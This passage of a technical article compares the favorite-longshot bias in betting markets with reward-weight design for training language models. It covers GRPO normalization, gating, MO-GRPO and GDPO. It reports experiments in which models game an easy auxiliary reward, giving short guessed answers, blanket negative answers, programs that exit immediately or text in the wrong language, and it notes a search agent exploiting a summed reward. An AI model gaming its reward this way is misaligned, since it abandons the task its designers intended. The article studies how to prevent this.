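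The Polymarket data fit neither explanation well. People are thought to misjudge very small and very large chances most, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the largest errors in the middle of the range. Contracts priced around 35 cents won about 6 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those around 60 cents won about 7 points more often. Below 10 cents, the error never exceeded 0.53 points.

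To test whether a taste for risk explains the bias, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified the 10% of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy longshots. These accounts made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value, so some people buy longshots habitually. These accounts lost 22.0%, compared with 20.3% for everyone else. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe take this as evidence against the idea that a distinct group of risk-lovers sustains the bias. But people who buy the same contract at the same price get the same return whatever their motives, so similar losses are weak evidence about why anyone bought.

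### Disagreement among bettors

In 1977, the economist Mukhtar Ali showed that a betting pool can produce the bias even if bettors have no taste for risk and are right on average. Suppose a favorite has an 80% chance of winning, and bettors' estimates are spread evenly between 70% and 90%. The odds are fair only if 80% of the money is on the favorite. But at those odds, only half of the bettors think the favorite is worth backing, so half of the money goes to the longshot. The odds on the favorite therefore have to become better than fair to attract enough bettors.

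With equal stakes and no takeout, the pool settles with 75% of the money on the favorite, because exactly 75% of bettors think its chance is above 75%. A bet on the favorite then gains 6.7% on average (0.80/0.75), and a bet on the longshot loses 20% (0.20/0.25).

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe consider this kind of explanation consistent with their results, though they did not test it. If the people who set a longshot's price are those who rate it most highly, they will be different people in each market. That would explain why losses occur among both experienced and inexperienced traders.

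### Bookmakers' defenses

Bookmakers set their own odds, so demand for longshots does not automatically change them. Whelan (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, argues that competition should prevent demand from changing them. If one bookmaker offers poor odds on longshots because longshots are popular, another can offer slightly better odds and take the business, so the bias in these markets must have another cause.

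The economist Hyun Song Shin proposed insiders. Some bettors may already know the result, and they do the most damage when the winner is a longshot. In a simplified version of the argument, insiders supply 2% of the money and always back the winner, while everyone else bets in proportion to the true chances. To break even on the bets it takes on a horse with chance p, the bookmaker has to offer

o = 1 / (0.02 + 0.98p)

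For a horse with a 50% chance, this gives odds of 1.96 instead of the fair 2.00, and an ordinary bettor loses 2% of the stake on average. For a horse with a 2% chance, it gives odds of about 25 instead of 50, and the average loss is nearly half the stake. Whelan doubts that Shin's model describes modern online betting. Shin assumed a single bookmaker with no competitors, and few people can have decisive private information about a major sporting event.

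Whelan's own explanation is that bookmakers dislike risk. Their margin discourages more bets on the favorite than on the longshot. Suppose again that the favorite has an 80% chance and that people's estimates run evenly from 75% to 85%. With a margin of 5%, backing the favorite looks worthwhile only to the 8% of potential customers who put its chance above 84.2%, while backing the longshot looks worthwhile to the 39% who put the favorite's chance below 78.9%. This leaves the bookmaker with a large, one-sided exposure to a longshot win.

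To reduce that exposure, the bookmaker can offer worse odds on the longshot and better odds on the favorite. Whelan's 2022 working paper, an earlier version of the same article, gives formulas for the odds that would eliminate the risk. In this example, they lower the longshot's odds from 4.75 to 4.18 and raise the favorite's from 1.19 to 1.23. Bettors' average loss, previously 5% on both bets, becomes 1.6% on the favorite and 16.4% on the longshot.

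The resulting pattern looks much like the losses Whelan found in 56,004 professional tennis matches. This is only weak evidence for the theory, because Whelan chose the amount of disagreement in the model himself. The theory also cannot apply to racetrack pools or exchanges, where the operator takes no risk on the result.

### Misleading forecasts

American racetracks publish a forecast of each horse's final odds, called the morning line, before betting opens. Green and colleagues collected these forecasts every morning for more than a year. The forecasts were too moderate for both favorites and longshots. Horses forecast at 1 to 1 started at 1 to 2 on average, and horses forecast at 30 to 1 started at more than 50 to 1. A beginner who trusts the morning line will therefore think a longshot at 50 to 1 is a bargain.

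The favorite-longshot bias was larger at tracks with less accurate morning lines (the track's forecast odds), ranging from no bias where the lines were accurate to a severe bias where they were badly distorted. A universal taste for risk or misjudgment of small chances can't easily explain this, unless the customers of different tracks happen to differ in the same way. The theory also fits Hong Kong, Japan and New Zealand, where tracks publish ratings instead of odds. The evidence is still correlational, because nobody assigned accurate forecasts to some tracks and inaccurate ones to others.

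Green and colleagues conclude that the bias has different causes in different markets, which is the most reasonable reading of the evidence as a whole. Morning lines cannot explain the bias in tennis betting, which has none, and bookmakers' fears cannot explain it in betting pools, where the bets themselves determine the odds.

### Why skilled money does not remove it

Most of this mispricing is smaller than the cost of exploiting it. A favorite that returns 85 cents per dollar is a much better bet than a longshot that returns 63, but it still loses 15 cents. Even a computer team with a rebate of 10 cents per dollar needs a return of more than 90 cents to make a profit, so it has no reason to back the average favorite. When a particular favorite returns more than that, the teams bet on it until the return falls to 90 cents. Green and colleagues observe that late money concentrates on favorites.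 This betting shrinks the bias but cannot eliminate it as long as skilled bettors pay any part of the takeout.

On Polymarket, fees are a less convincing obstacle, since longshots also lost money in markets with no reported fee. The low return from betting against longshots is a more likely one. The average longshot purchase cost 1.17 cents per contract, and these contracts won about 0.94% of the time, so buyers lost an average of 19% of a very small stake. Someone who takes the other side has to put up 98.83 cents to earn an average of 0.23 cents, a return of about 0.23% before any fee, and the money may be tied up for months.

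Qiu and Qiu simulated this trade on the temperature markets. Of the 11,924 bets against longshots, 97.8% won, but all the bets together lost 0.13% before fees and 0.23% after.

One finding does not fit this account. Some Polymarket events let traders share collateral across several questions, so that selling longshots requires less cash. If the bias persists because tying up money is costly, longshot buyers should lose less in those events. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that they lost more, 25.8% of the money they spent, compared with 9.8% in other events. The two groups of events differ in other ways, so this result does not refute the explanation, but it does not support it either.

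Some errors are also larger than any margin. Qiu and Qiu's simulated bets against overpriced temperature favorites gained 51% after fees. However, they simulated only 184 bets of $10 each and assumed that a trader could always buy at the average price. Such an error may persist because traders can make too little money from it, or because skilled traders have not yet noticed it.

### What carries over to reward weights

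No study has compared these mechanisms with reward design, so the parallels have to rest on how each mechanism works. Most of them need a market. Customers' stakes move the odds in a pool, and a bookmaker shades the odds because of who might be betting or how much a result would cost. A hand-set weight has no customers competing for it. The favorite-longshot bias is therefore no evidence that designers overpay rare outcomes. (Taken literally, the parallel would suggest the opposite. People who back longshots pay too much for their bets, which means that the payout is too small for the chance of collecting it.)

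Misjudged chances are the only cause that could affect a designer directly. A designer who sets a bonus for a rare success has to guess how often the model will achieve it, and people may overrate small chances in that setting too, although it is unknown whether designers do. In Shin's theory, the bookmaker deliberately sets odds that are poor forecasts, because accurate odds would lose money to insiders. A designer may likewise give a low weight to a valuable property because it is easy to fake, so a weight that differs from the property's value is not necessarily a mistake.

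The Kalshi result does not transfer directly, because a weighted sum always values a combination at exactly the sum of its components. A designer may value the combination at more or less than that, and checking the components one at a time will not reveal the difference. The Polymarket result does apply to this checking, because whether a component appears to give too much reward can depend on whether the designer averages over answers, prompts or types of task.

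People have known about the favorite-longshot bias for more than 75 years, and it persists where nobody gains by correcting it. Skilled bettors cannot cover their costs, and some operators earn more if it stays. Green and colleagues estimate that misleading morning lines raise a track's income by as much as 25%, because skilled bettors pay the track to exploit the errors those lines create.

Errors in reward weights last for a different reason. An optimizer does gain from them, but this doesn't change a hand-set weight, so the error remains until the designer finds and corrects it.

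## Why an easy reward displaces a harder and more important one

Many reward functions combine a reward for something hard with a reward for something easy. For example, a model trained to give correct, short answers may find the correct answer only occasionally, but it can produce a short one every time. Training can then push the model toward short answers until it stops solving problems, even if both rewards measure exactly what the designer intended.

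### The break-even rule

Li and colleagues study this failure in a simplified setting with one prompt and three possible actions. One action earns nothing. Another, the shortcut, always earns the auxiliary reward, as a bare guess does when the designer rewards brevity. The third, the attempt, aims at the primary reward, as a full worked solution does. The shortcut and the attempt each earn both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, the shortcut earns only the auxiliary reward, and the attempt earns the primary reward with probability ρ.

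| Action | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Attempt | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

With weights w_P and w_A, the expected rewards are

shortcut: η(w_P + w_A) + (1 − η)·w_A

attempt: η(w_P + w_A) + (1 − η)·ρ·w_P

The first terms are identical, so the attempt's advantage over the shortcut is (1 − η)(ρ·w_P − w_A). The weighted sum therefore favors the attempt only if

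ρ·w_P > w_A

The chance of earning both rewards affects the size of the gap but not which action scores higher. Making the two rewards easier to earn together, for example by loosening the length limit, helps only if it also raises ρ.

Even if a designer gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, the reward favors a guess on any problem where attempts succeed less than about 11% of the time, the break-even rate of 0.1/0.9.

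If 0.9 and 0.1 describe what the designer values, guessing is the right behavior on such a prompt, but few designers intend that. Someone who adds a small brevity reward usually wants the shorter of two correct answers, not a short wrong answer in place of a difficult attempt. The sum rewards brevity in both cases.

The rule is exact for the simplest training algorithms, which directly maximize expected reward. It is only approximate for GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can cancel a small weight on hard prompts.

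### One weight for every prompt

A bookmaker sets new odds for each race, but a designer usually sets one pair of weights for thousands of prompts. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 amount to offering decimal odds of 9.00 on all of them. A bettor facing those odds would back every horse with more than an 11% chance of winning and ignore the rest. The same weights favor an attempt on problems that the model solves 60% or 20% of the time, and a guess on problems that it solves 5% of the time.

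Lowering the auxiliary weight moves the threshold, but a weight small enough for the hardest prompts has little effect on easy ones, where brevity sacrifices the least accuracy. To keep the model attempting a problem it solves 1% of the time, brevity must be worth less than a hundredth of correctness. On an easy problem, a long method might be right 95% of the time and a short one 93%. The designer may well prefer the short method, but at that weight the two extra points of accuracy outweigh the brevity reward.

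Some training methods set a separate length penalty for each prompt. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) samples several answers to estimate how often the model solves a prompt, and penalizes extra length more on prompts that it solves often. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the length penalty on a correct answer by the prompt's solve rate, but applies the full penalty to wrong answers. This reduces the penalty on hard prompts less than it may appear to. If 10% of long attempts succeed, those attempts get a tenth of the penalty and the other 90% get all of it, so the average is still 91% of the full penalty.

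### What happens when both rewards count equally

With equal weights, the break-even condition becomes ρ > 1, which no attempt can meet. Li and colleagues prove a more general theorem about symmetric rules, which give the same total when the two scores are swapped. Adding the scores with equal weights is one such rule, and taking the higher of the two is another. The theorem also requires the rule to give a higher total for one success than for none, and at least as high a total for two as for one. If η and ρ are also both below 1, GRPO's average update drives the probability of the shortcut toward 1. This holds for any starting policy that gives each action some chance, even if the attempt starts out much more likely.

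The proof compares the shortcut and the attempt under the same luck. When luck brings both rewards, the two actions earn the same amount. Otherwise, the shortcut always earns the reward for one success, while the attempt earns it only with probability ρ. The shortcut therefore never earns less than the attempt and sometimes earns more.

A response's GRPO advantage (its reward relative to the rest of its group) never falls when its own reward rises and the others stay fixed. The shortcut therefore has a higher average advantage than the attempt, whatever mix of actions the policy currently produces. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so the action that earns no reward has a negative average advantage, and the policy stops producing it. Once only the shortcut and the attempt remain, the shortcut's average advantage must be positive and the attempt's negative, so the policy ends up producing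 only the shortcut.

Training can appear to be working before the easy reward displaces the harder one. Li and colleagues calculate a case in which attempts succeed 90% of the time when the two rewards do not coincide, and the policy starts with 45% attempts, 5% shortcuts and 50% responses that earn nothing. At first attempts become more common, because they replace the unrewarded responses and outnumber the shortcuts, but then the shortcut overtakes them. For a designer who values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the policy's value declines toward 0.19, although attempting every time would be worth 0.83.

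The theorem describes only the eventual outcome. The shortcut needs about 10,000 updates to reach 99% in this example, and about a million in another. The theorem also covers only one prompt and ignores random variation between groups. Experiments are needed to determine whether the takeover happens within a normal training run.

### Experiments on math problems

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, two small open models from Alibaba, on hard math problems for 500 steps. Correctness was always the primary reward. The auxiliary reward went to responses shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) in one setting, and to any negative final answer in the other. The second auxiliary reward is deliberately faulty, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer.

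The table gives pass@4, the chance that at least one of four responses to a problem is correct, on 1,498 problems that the models had not trained on.

| Reward rule | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
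| Equal weights, Dr.GRPO | 0.174 | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.039 |
| Equal weights, MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Self-adjusting weight (Lagrangian) | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| Distance from the best trade-offs (PG-OT) | 0.151 | 0.032 | 0.203 | 0.040 |
| Gating | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

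(Dr.GRPO omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and MO-GRPO rescales each reward separately before adding them.)

With equal weights, the brevity reward cut responses to an average of nine tokens, enough for an answer template and a guessed number. When asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, the smaller model answered 1, but the correct answer is 4. In the negative-answer setting, at least 99.9% of final answers were negative.

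The brevity runs had less than half the pass@4 of the models trained on correctness alone. The untrained models scored no better than the brevity runs, or even worse, but they are a weaker comparison. They wrote almost 500 tokens on average with a limit of 512, so many of their responses probably ran out of room before reaching an answer.

Taking the lower of the two scores does not prevent the problem. A wrong answer then earns nothing, but neither does a correct answer of more than 200 tokens. A short guess that is right one time in eight therefore has a higher expected reward than a long solution that is always right.

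The self-adjusting rule shows how hard it is to recover from a collapse. It lowers the auxiliary weight whenever more than half of the responses earn the auxiliary reward. The weight fell to zero within about twenty steps of the share passing half, and training continued on correctness alone. Pass@4 still ended at the same level as with equal weights. A model that has stopped writing solutions produces few correct ones for the algorithm to reinforce.

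### Why smaller weights only delayed the collapse

Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked in one of the four cases. With the negative-answer reward, the larger model reached a pass@4 of 0.616, close to the 0.634 it reached with correctness alone, and gave negative answers only 4% of the time. The same weights failed for the larger model with the brevity reward, and for the smaller model with either auxiliary reward.

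Li and colleagues then varied the auxiliary weight between 0.1 and 0.5 for the smaller model in the negative-answer setting. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and 2 to 3% of responses correct, compared with 31% for training on correctness alone. They did not test weights below 0.1, so a smaller weight might have worked.

The break-even rule explains only part of this. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the collapsed model in that setting earned an average reward of about 0.12, while the model trained on correctness alone would have earned about 0.28. The two brevity runs also ended below their correctness-only counterparts, at 0.24 against 0.29 for the smaller model and 0.28 against 0.47 for the larger one. Li and colleagues do not state these totals, which follow from the accuracy and auxiliary rates they report. In all three runs, training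 failed to find the behavior with the higher reward, which was also the behavior the designer wanted.

The models probably settled on the shortcut because it earned more reward at the start of training. Before training, 6.8% of the smaller model's responses and 4.9% of the larger model's were correct, both below the 11% needed for attempts to be worthwhile under these weights. The models stopped attempting problems before they could have become good enough to reach that threshold. A bettor offered odds of 9.00 on every race can still choose race by race, but the collapsed models used the shortcut on almost every problem. This is probably because one network produces all the answers, so a habit reinforced on hard problems spreads to easier ones. This account is incomplete, since the larger model also started below 11% in the one case that succeeded.

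### Other models and tasks

The collapse also occurred in Llama models and a larger Qwen model. With equal weights and the negative-answer reward, two models from Meta's Llama family fell to a pass@4 of about 0.08, compared with 0.93 or more when trained for correctness alone. Qwen3-30B-A3B did about as well as with correctness-only training for most of its run and then collapsed, ending with 4.4% of responses correct instead of 70.8%. With the brevity reward, its accuracy collapsed early, recovered and then oscillated, ending at 57.9%.

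Li and colleagues also trained the two smaller Qwen models to write programs, with a reward for speed. One version rewarded programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can do. The other set the limit at 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met.

| Reward rule | 1.7B, 60 ms | 1.7B, 3 ms | 4B, 60 ms | 4B, 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
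| Equal weights | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.108 |
| Gating | 0.355 | 0.335 | 0.595 | 0.585 |

Under equal weights and the 3-millisecond reward, the models learned to write programs that exit almost immediately. The pass@4 figures come from only 185 problems, so small differences between gating and rewarding correctness alone mean little, but the drop under equal weights is far too large to be noise.

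The damage is smaller when a model can earn the auxiliary reward and still do the main task. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, rewarded models for correct math answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy dropped. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, fell from 55.4% before training to 50.2% after training with GRPO. For the larger model, lowering the length weight from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly made this more frequent. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model often maximizes a much easier reward "regardless of the assigned weights". Their result at 0.25 makes that too strong, but a designer can still halve a weight and see almost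 no effect.

### Weights that adapt during training

Yuan and colleagues recorded a collapse in accuracy when they trained a math model with equal weights on correctness, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, while the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973. The combined reward for format and length rose from about 1.19 to 1.88 out of a possible 2. By step 40, most answers were short, well formatted and wrong, but anyone watching only the total reward would have thought that training was going unusually well.

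The length limit was generous, with full reward up to 2,800 tokens and none at 3,000, where generation stopped. But a response that hits the limit usually also lacks the closing marker that the format requires, so it loses both the length and format rewards. If a quarter of full solutions overrun, full solutions lose an average of half a point of reward. They then have to be 50 percentage points more accurate than guesses to earn the same total reward.

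Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to recalculate the weights during training. Each component's weight is proportional to the product of three factors. The first increases when the component's average score is below that of the other components, the second when its scores vary widely, and the third when its scores have recently stagnated or declined. The method then rescales the weights to average 1.

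For example, suppose accuracy averages 0.25 and format and length average 0.95 each. With the settings used for math, and with the other two factors equal across components, the first factor raises the weight on accuracy to about 2.45 and lowers the weights on format and length to about 0.27 each. Giving up the format and length rewards for a chance at a correct answer is then worthwhile if that chance exceeds 22%, whereas with equal weights it is never worthwhile.

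The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three sets of competition and textbook problems. All scores are out of 100.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed, equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed, double weight on accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Adaptive | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Both sets of fixed weights made the model worse at math than it had been before training. Doubling the weight on accuracy recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The adaptive weights improved accuracy but lowered the score on each auxiliary component by about 25 points, which is a reasonable trade only if correctness matters more.

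The gain varied a lot between tasks. When Llama-3.1-8B answered questions with citations, adaptive weights raised correctness from 37.4 to 65.7 and also improved the citations. In open-ended conversation, the average score rose only from 78.9 to 79.5, as measured by the same reward model used in training. Most of the results come from single runs. The math results also use the best of the settings tried, although the worst still reached an accuracy of 54.5.

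The design of adaptive weights creates two weaknesses. At any moment, the same weights apply to every prompt, so hard prompts can still favor the shortcut. The method also raises the weight of whichever component lags, regardless of its importance. If correctness were easy and formatting hard, it would shift weight toward formatting unless the designer had set a preference in advance, an option Yuan and colleagues provide.

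### Gating

Gating uses the designer's knowledge of which reward matters most. The model receives the auxiliary reward only if it has also earned the primary one. For one auxiliary reward, Li and colleagues use the formula

R = R_P · (1 + λ·R_A) / (1 + λ)

where R_P and R_A are 0 or 1, and λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, the value used in their main experiments, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct one earns 1.

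In the three-action model, the attempt's expected reward now exceeds the shortcut's by (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ). This is positive for every success rate above zero, so there is no break-even rate, and prompts of different difficulty no longer need different reward weights. A second theorem reverses the first by showing that if η < 1, ρ > 0 and λ > 0, GRPO's average update drives the probability of the attempt toward 1 from any starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

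In the experiments, gating prevented every collapse. In the negative-answer setting, it matched training on correctness alone. In the brevity setting, it shortened responses by 33% for the smaller Qwen model and 44% for the larger one, but lowered pass@4 by 3 to 5 points. The larger model's single-response accuracy fell further, from 50.3% to 43.8%. The two Llama models lost more accuracy, dropping from 76.6% each with correctness alone to 65.7% and 62.7% with gated brevity.

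The three-action model leaves out one source of this loss. It assumes that the shortcut and the attempt earn both rewards equally often, but a brief method that is right less often can still earn more reward. Suppose a long solution is right 50% of the time and a brief one 30%. With λ = 1, the long solution earns 0.25 on average and the brief one earns 0.30, so the gated reward favors the less accurate method. In general, a brief method wins if its accuracy is more than 1/(1 + λ) of the long method's. In terms of expected reward, a designer can therefore limit the loss of accuracy by choosing a small λ, but the evidence that this works in practice is weak. When Li and colleagues varied λ from 0.25 to 4 on the smaller Qwen model, accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% with no clear trend.

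Gated training rewarded brevity only in correct answers, but the smaller model also wrote shorter answers to problems it failed to solve. After this training, 39% of its responses were short and wrong, compared with 7% after training on correctness alone.

Liu and colleagues tested a simpler gate, which pays the length reward only for correct answers. With GRPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. With their own algorithm, GDPO, which rescales each component separately, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7% and overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. After gating, lowering the length weight steadily increased the number of long answers, as a designer would expect. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, Verma (2026) also turned to a correctness gate after a search agent exploited a plain sum of rewards.

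### Where gating falls short

A gate protects the primary reward only when some answers fail. If all the sampled answers to a prompt are correct, they differ only in the auxiliary reward, which alone determines which answers the algorithm reinforces. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) found in *CONCUR* that this can hurt performance. They trained three models on math, code, instruction following and writing, with length rewards gated in every task and a gated quality score for writing. Removing all the gated rewards raised math scores by more than seven points on each model, but it also lowered writing scores by more than four points. Halving their weights instead helped math far less.

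Leng and colleagues therefore change how the algorithm uses the gated scores. Their method adjusts each auxiliary score as little as possible so that an answer with a higher primary score never gets a lower auxiliary score than an answer with a lower primary score, and all answers with a perfect primary score get the same auxiliary score. On the smallest of the three models, the math score rose from 41.3 to 48.8 and the writing score from 62.3 to 68.6. However, the length reward no longer distinguishes short from long among fully correct math answers, even though it was added to do so. The length score on math fell during training.

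A gate also removes the reward for good properties in failed answers. This is usually harmless when the property is brevity. But if the auxiliary reward is for avoiding dangerous advice, a safe wrong answer and a dangerous one both get zero reward, even though the designer probably wants the model to learn the difference.

Gating depends above all on a trustworthy primary reward. If the correctness check accepts a wrong answer, that answer earns the primary reward and can earn the auxiliary one too. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) examines a gate for problems with no answer key. The gate opens when a response agrees with the majority of the sampled answers, so if all of those answers share the same mistake, it opens for every one of them. Li and colleagues choose the primary reward through short trial runs on each component alone, but they acknowledge that the chosen reward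 may not match what the designer wants. Their method also requires exactly one primary reward, so they leave open what to do when several matter equally.

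## How training changes the weights a designer sets

A designer who gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity a weight of 0.1 decides how much each adds to an answer's total reward. GRPO converts this total into an advantage and trains on that. The advantage measures how far the total lies from its group's mean, in units of the group's standard deviation. This conversion can change how much each component influences the training updates, sometimes so much that brevity has more influence than correctness. That influence is the component's effective weight, as opposed to the weight written in the reward function.

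### Influence depends on variation

Let σₖ be the standard deviation of component k within a group of answers, and σ_R the standard deviation of the total reward. Let zₖ be an answer's score on component k after subtracting the group's mean for that component and dividing by σₖ. An answer's total then differs from the group's mean by w₁σ₁z₁ + w₂σ₂z₂ + …, and dividing by σ_R gives the advantage:

A = (w₁σ₁/σ_R)·z₁ + (w₂σ₂/σ_R)·z₂ + …

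The effective weight of component k is therefore wₖσₖ/σ_R, a formula that *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also derives. The denominator is the same for every component, so a component's relative influence depends on its weight times its standard deviation. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same result for equal weights by calculating the correlation between each component and the advantage. This correlation equals the effective weight when the components are independent. Otherwise, positive correlation with other components increases a component's influence, and negative correlation reduces it.

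A component that scores 0 or 1 and succeeds with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half of the answers succeed, and approaches zero when nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. On a very hard problem, the two components might compare as follows.

| Component | Written weight | Success rate | Standard deviation | Weight × deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
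| Correctness | 0.9 | 0.25% | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| Brevity | 0.1 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.050 |

Correctness has nine times the written weight but slightly less influence.

The table assumes a very large group, and the imbalance is worse in the smaller groups used in practice. With 16 answers per group, about 96% of groups contain no correct answer. In those groups, correctness has no influence and brevity determines every advantage. Nearly all the other groups contain a single correct answer, and in them correctness has over four times the influence of brevity. Over many groups, the correlation with the advantage is about 0.19 for correctness and 0.94 for brevity, so correctness has about a fifth of brevity's influence.

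Some of this is unavoidable, because an algorithm that learns by comparing answers cannot learn about correctness from answers that are all wrong. But dividing by σ_R is a design choice, and it makes the problem worse.

### How a small weight disappears

Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong and two of them are short. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. With a brevity weight of 1, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are the same. A weight of 0.001 would also give the same advantages.

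If K of n answers earn the only reward on offer, each of them gets an advantage of √((n − K)/K). A wrong answer that is the only one of 16 to be rewarded for being short gets 3.87, the same advantage a single correct answer would get if the designer rewarded only correctness.

Li and colleagues calculated how this affects the break-even rule, under which attempting a problem is worthwhile only if the success rate exceeds the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight. They used their three-action model (attempt, shortcut or neither) with groups of eight answers and no chance of earning both rewards at once. The table gives the largest ratio of auxiliary to primary weight at which the policy still attempts the problem at the end of training.

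| Attempts that succeed | Break-even rule | GRPO, starting with 85% attempts | GRPO, starting with 10% attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.21 | none found |

On easy prompts, GRPO tolerates a larger auxiliary weight than the rule allows. A single shortcut in a group of successful attempts gets an advantage of −2.65 even if its reward is only slightly lower than theirs. On hard prompts, GRPO's division by the standard deviation favors the shortcut. When 20% of attempts succeed, the shortcut wins even if the model starts by attempting the task 85% of the time. This happened at every ratio Li and colleagues tried, down to 0.001. A designer therefore can't protect hard prompts by choosing a very small weight.

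The division also makes a fixed reward behave somewhat like a betting pool. In a pool with equal stakes and no takeout, if K of n bettors back the winner, each makes a profit of (n − K)/K per unit staked. In a group with only two reward levels, GRPO's advantage for the higher-reward answers is the square root of that profit. This parallel follows from the two formulas and does not come from either literature. In a group of 16, a short answer gets an advantage of 3.87 when it is the only short one, but only 0.26 when 15 are short. Unlike a bet in a pool with a takeout, a short answer never becomes a losing choice, and its advantage stays positive until every answer in the group is short.

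The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr.GRPO does. The advantages in the group with no correct answers are then ±0.05 instead of ±1, and the break-even rule holds exactly. But Ichihara and colleagues show that this doesn't change each component's correlation with the advantage within a group, so a component that varies more still has more influence.

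Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this remedy on a model learning to call software tools, with a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. After ordinary GRPO, 76% of the model's outputs had the right format. Without the division, the average over five runs was 0%. They attribute this to unstable training. The scores' different ranges probably also contributed. When a group's correctness scores are similar, the division enlarges small differences in format. Without it, the correctness score dominates throughout because it has the wider range.

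### MO-GRPO: equal influence for every component

Ichihara and colleagues instead standardize each component before adding them up:

A = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ

If the k components are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√k with the advantage, whatever its original scale. With two components, each correlation is 0.71. By comparison, GRPO gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 if the two components have standard deviations of 1 and 5.

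Their main experiment trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward combined BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation accuracy, with a readability score, which varied more within groups. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, then compared the trained models' translations with those of the untrained model.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to untrained model |
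|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, before training | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Llama, before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy. In one example, the Llama model answered in simple English instead of Japanese and earned a readability score of 0.99. The same thing happened with translation into Chinese, where the share of the Llama model's outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% with GRPO and 70.7% with Dr.GRPO. With MO-GRPO, the share fell to 5.6%.

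In the Chinese experiment, much of the problem came from a faulty component. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2%, and the judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, up from 33.2%. MO-GRPO reached 74.0%. Standardizing the components had made the fault less harmful, but repairing the score removed most of the difference between the methods.

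MO-GRPO also made little progress when the components conflicted. On general instructions, one component was a reward model that tends to favor long answers, and the other rewarded answers close to a reference length. The Qwen model's scores went from 5.55 to 5.51 on the first and from 0.42 to 0.44 on the second. Ichihara and colleagues consider staying near the starting point the best outcome when both rewards matter. It is safer than improving the first score at the expense of the second, as GRPO did, but training achieved almost nothing.

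Equal influence is also the wrong goal for a designer who values correctness more than brevity. In MO-GRPO's basic form, the designer can't express that preference, because dividing a component by its own standard deviation cancels any weight applied to it. Ichihara and colleagues suggested multiplying the standardized scores by weights but did not test this.

### GDPO: weights after standardization

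Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization), applies the weights at that later point:

A = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

It then subtracts the mean of these values over the whole training batch, which contains many groups, and divides by their standard deviation. This keeps the updates at a similar size however many components there are.

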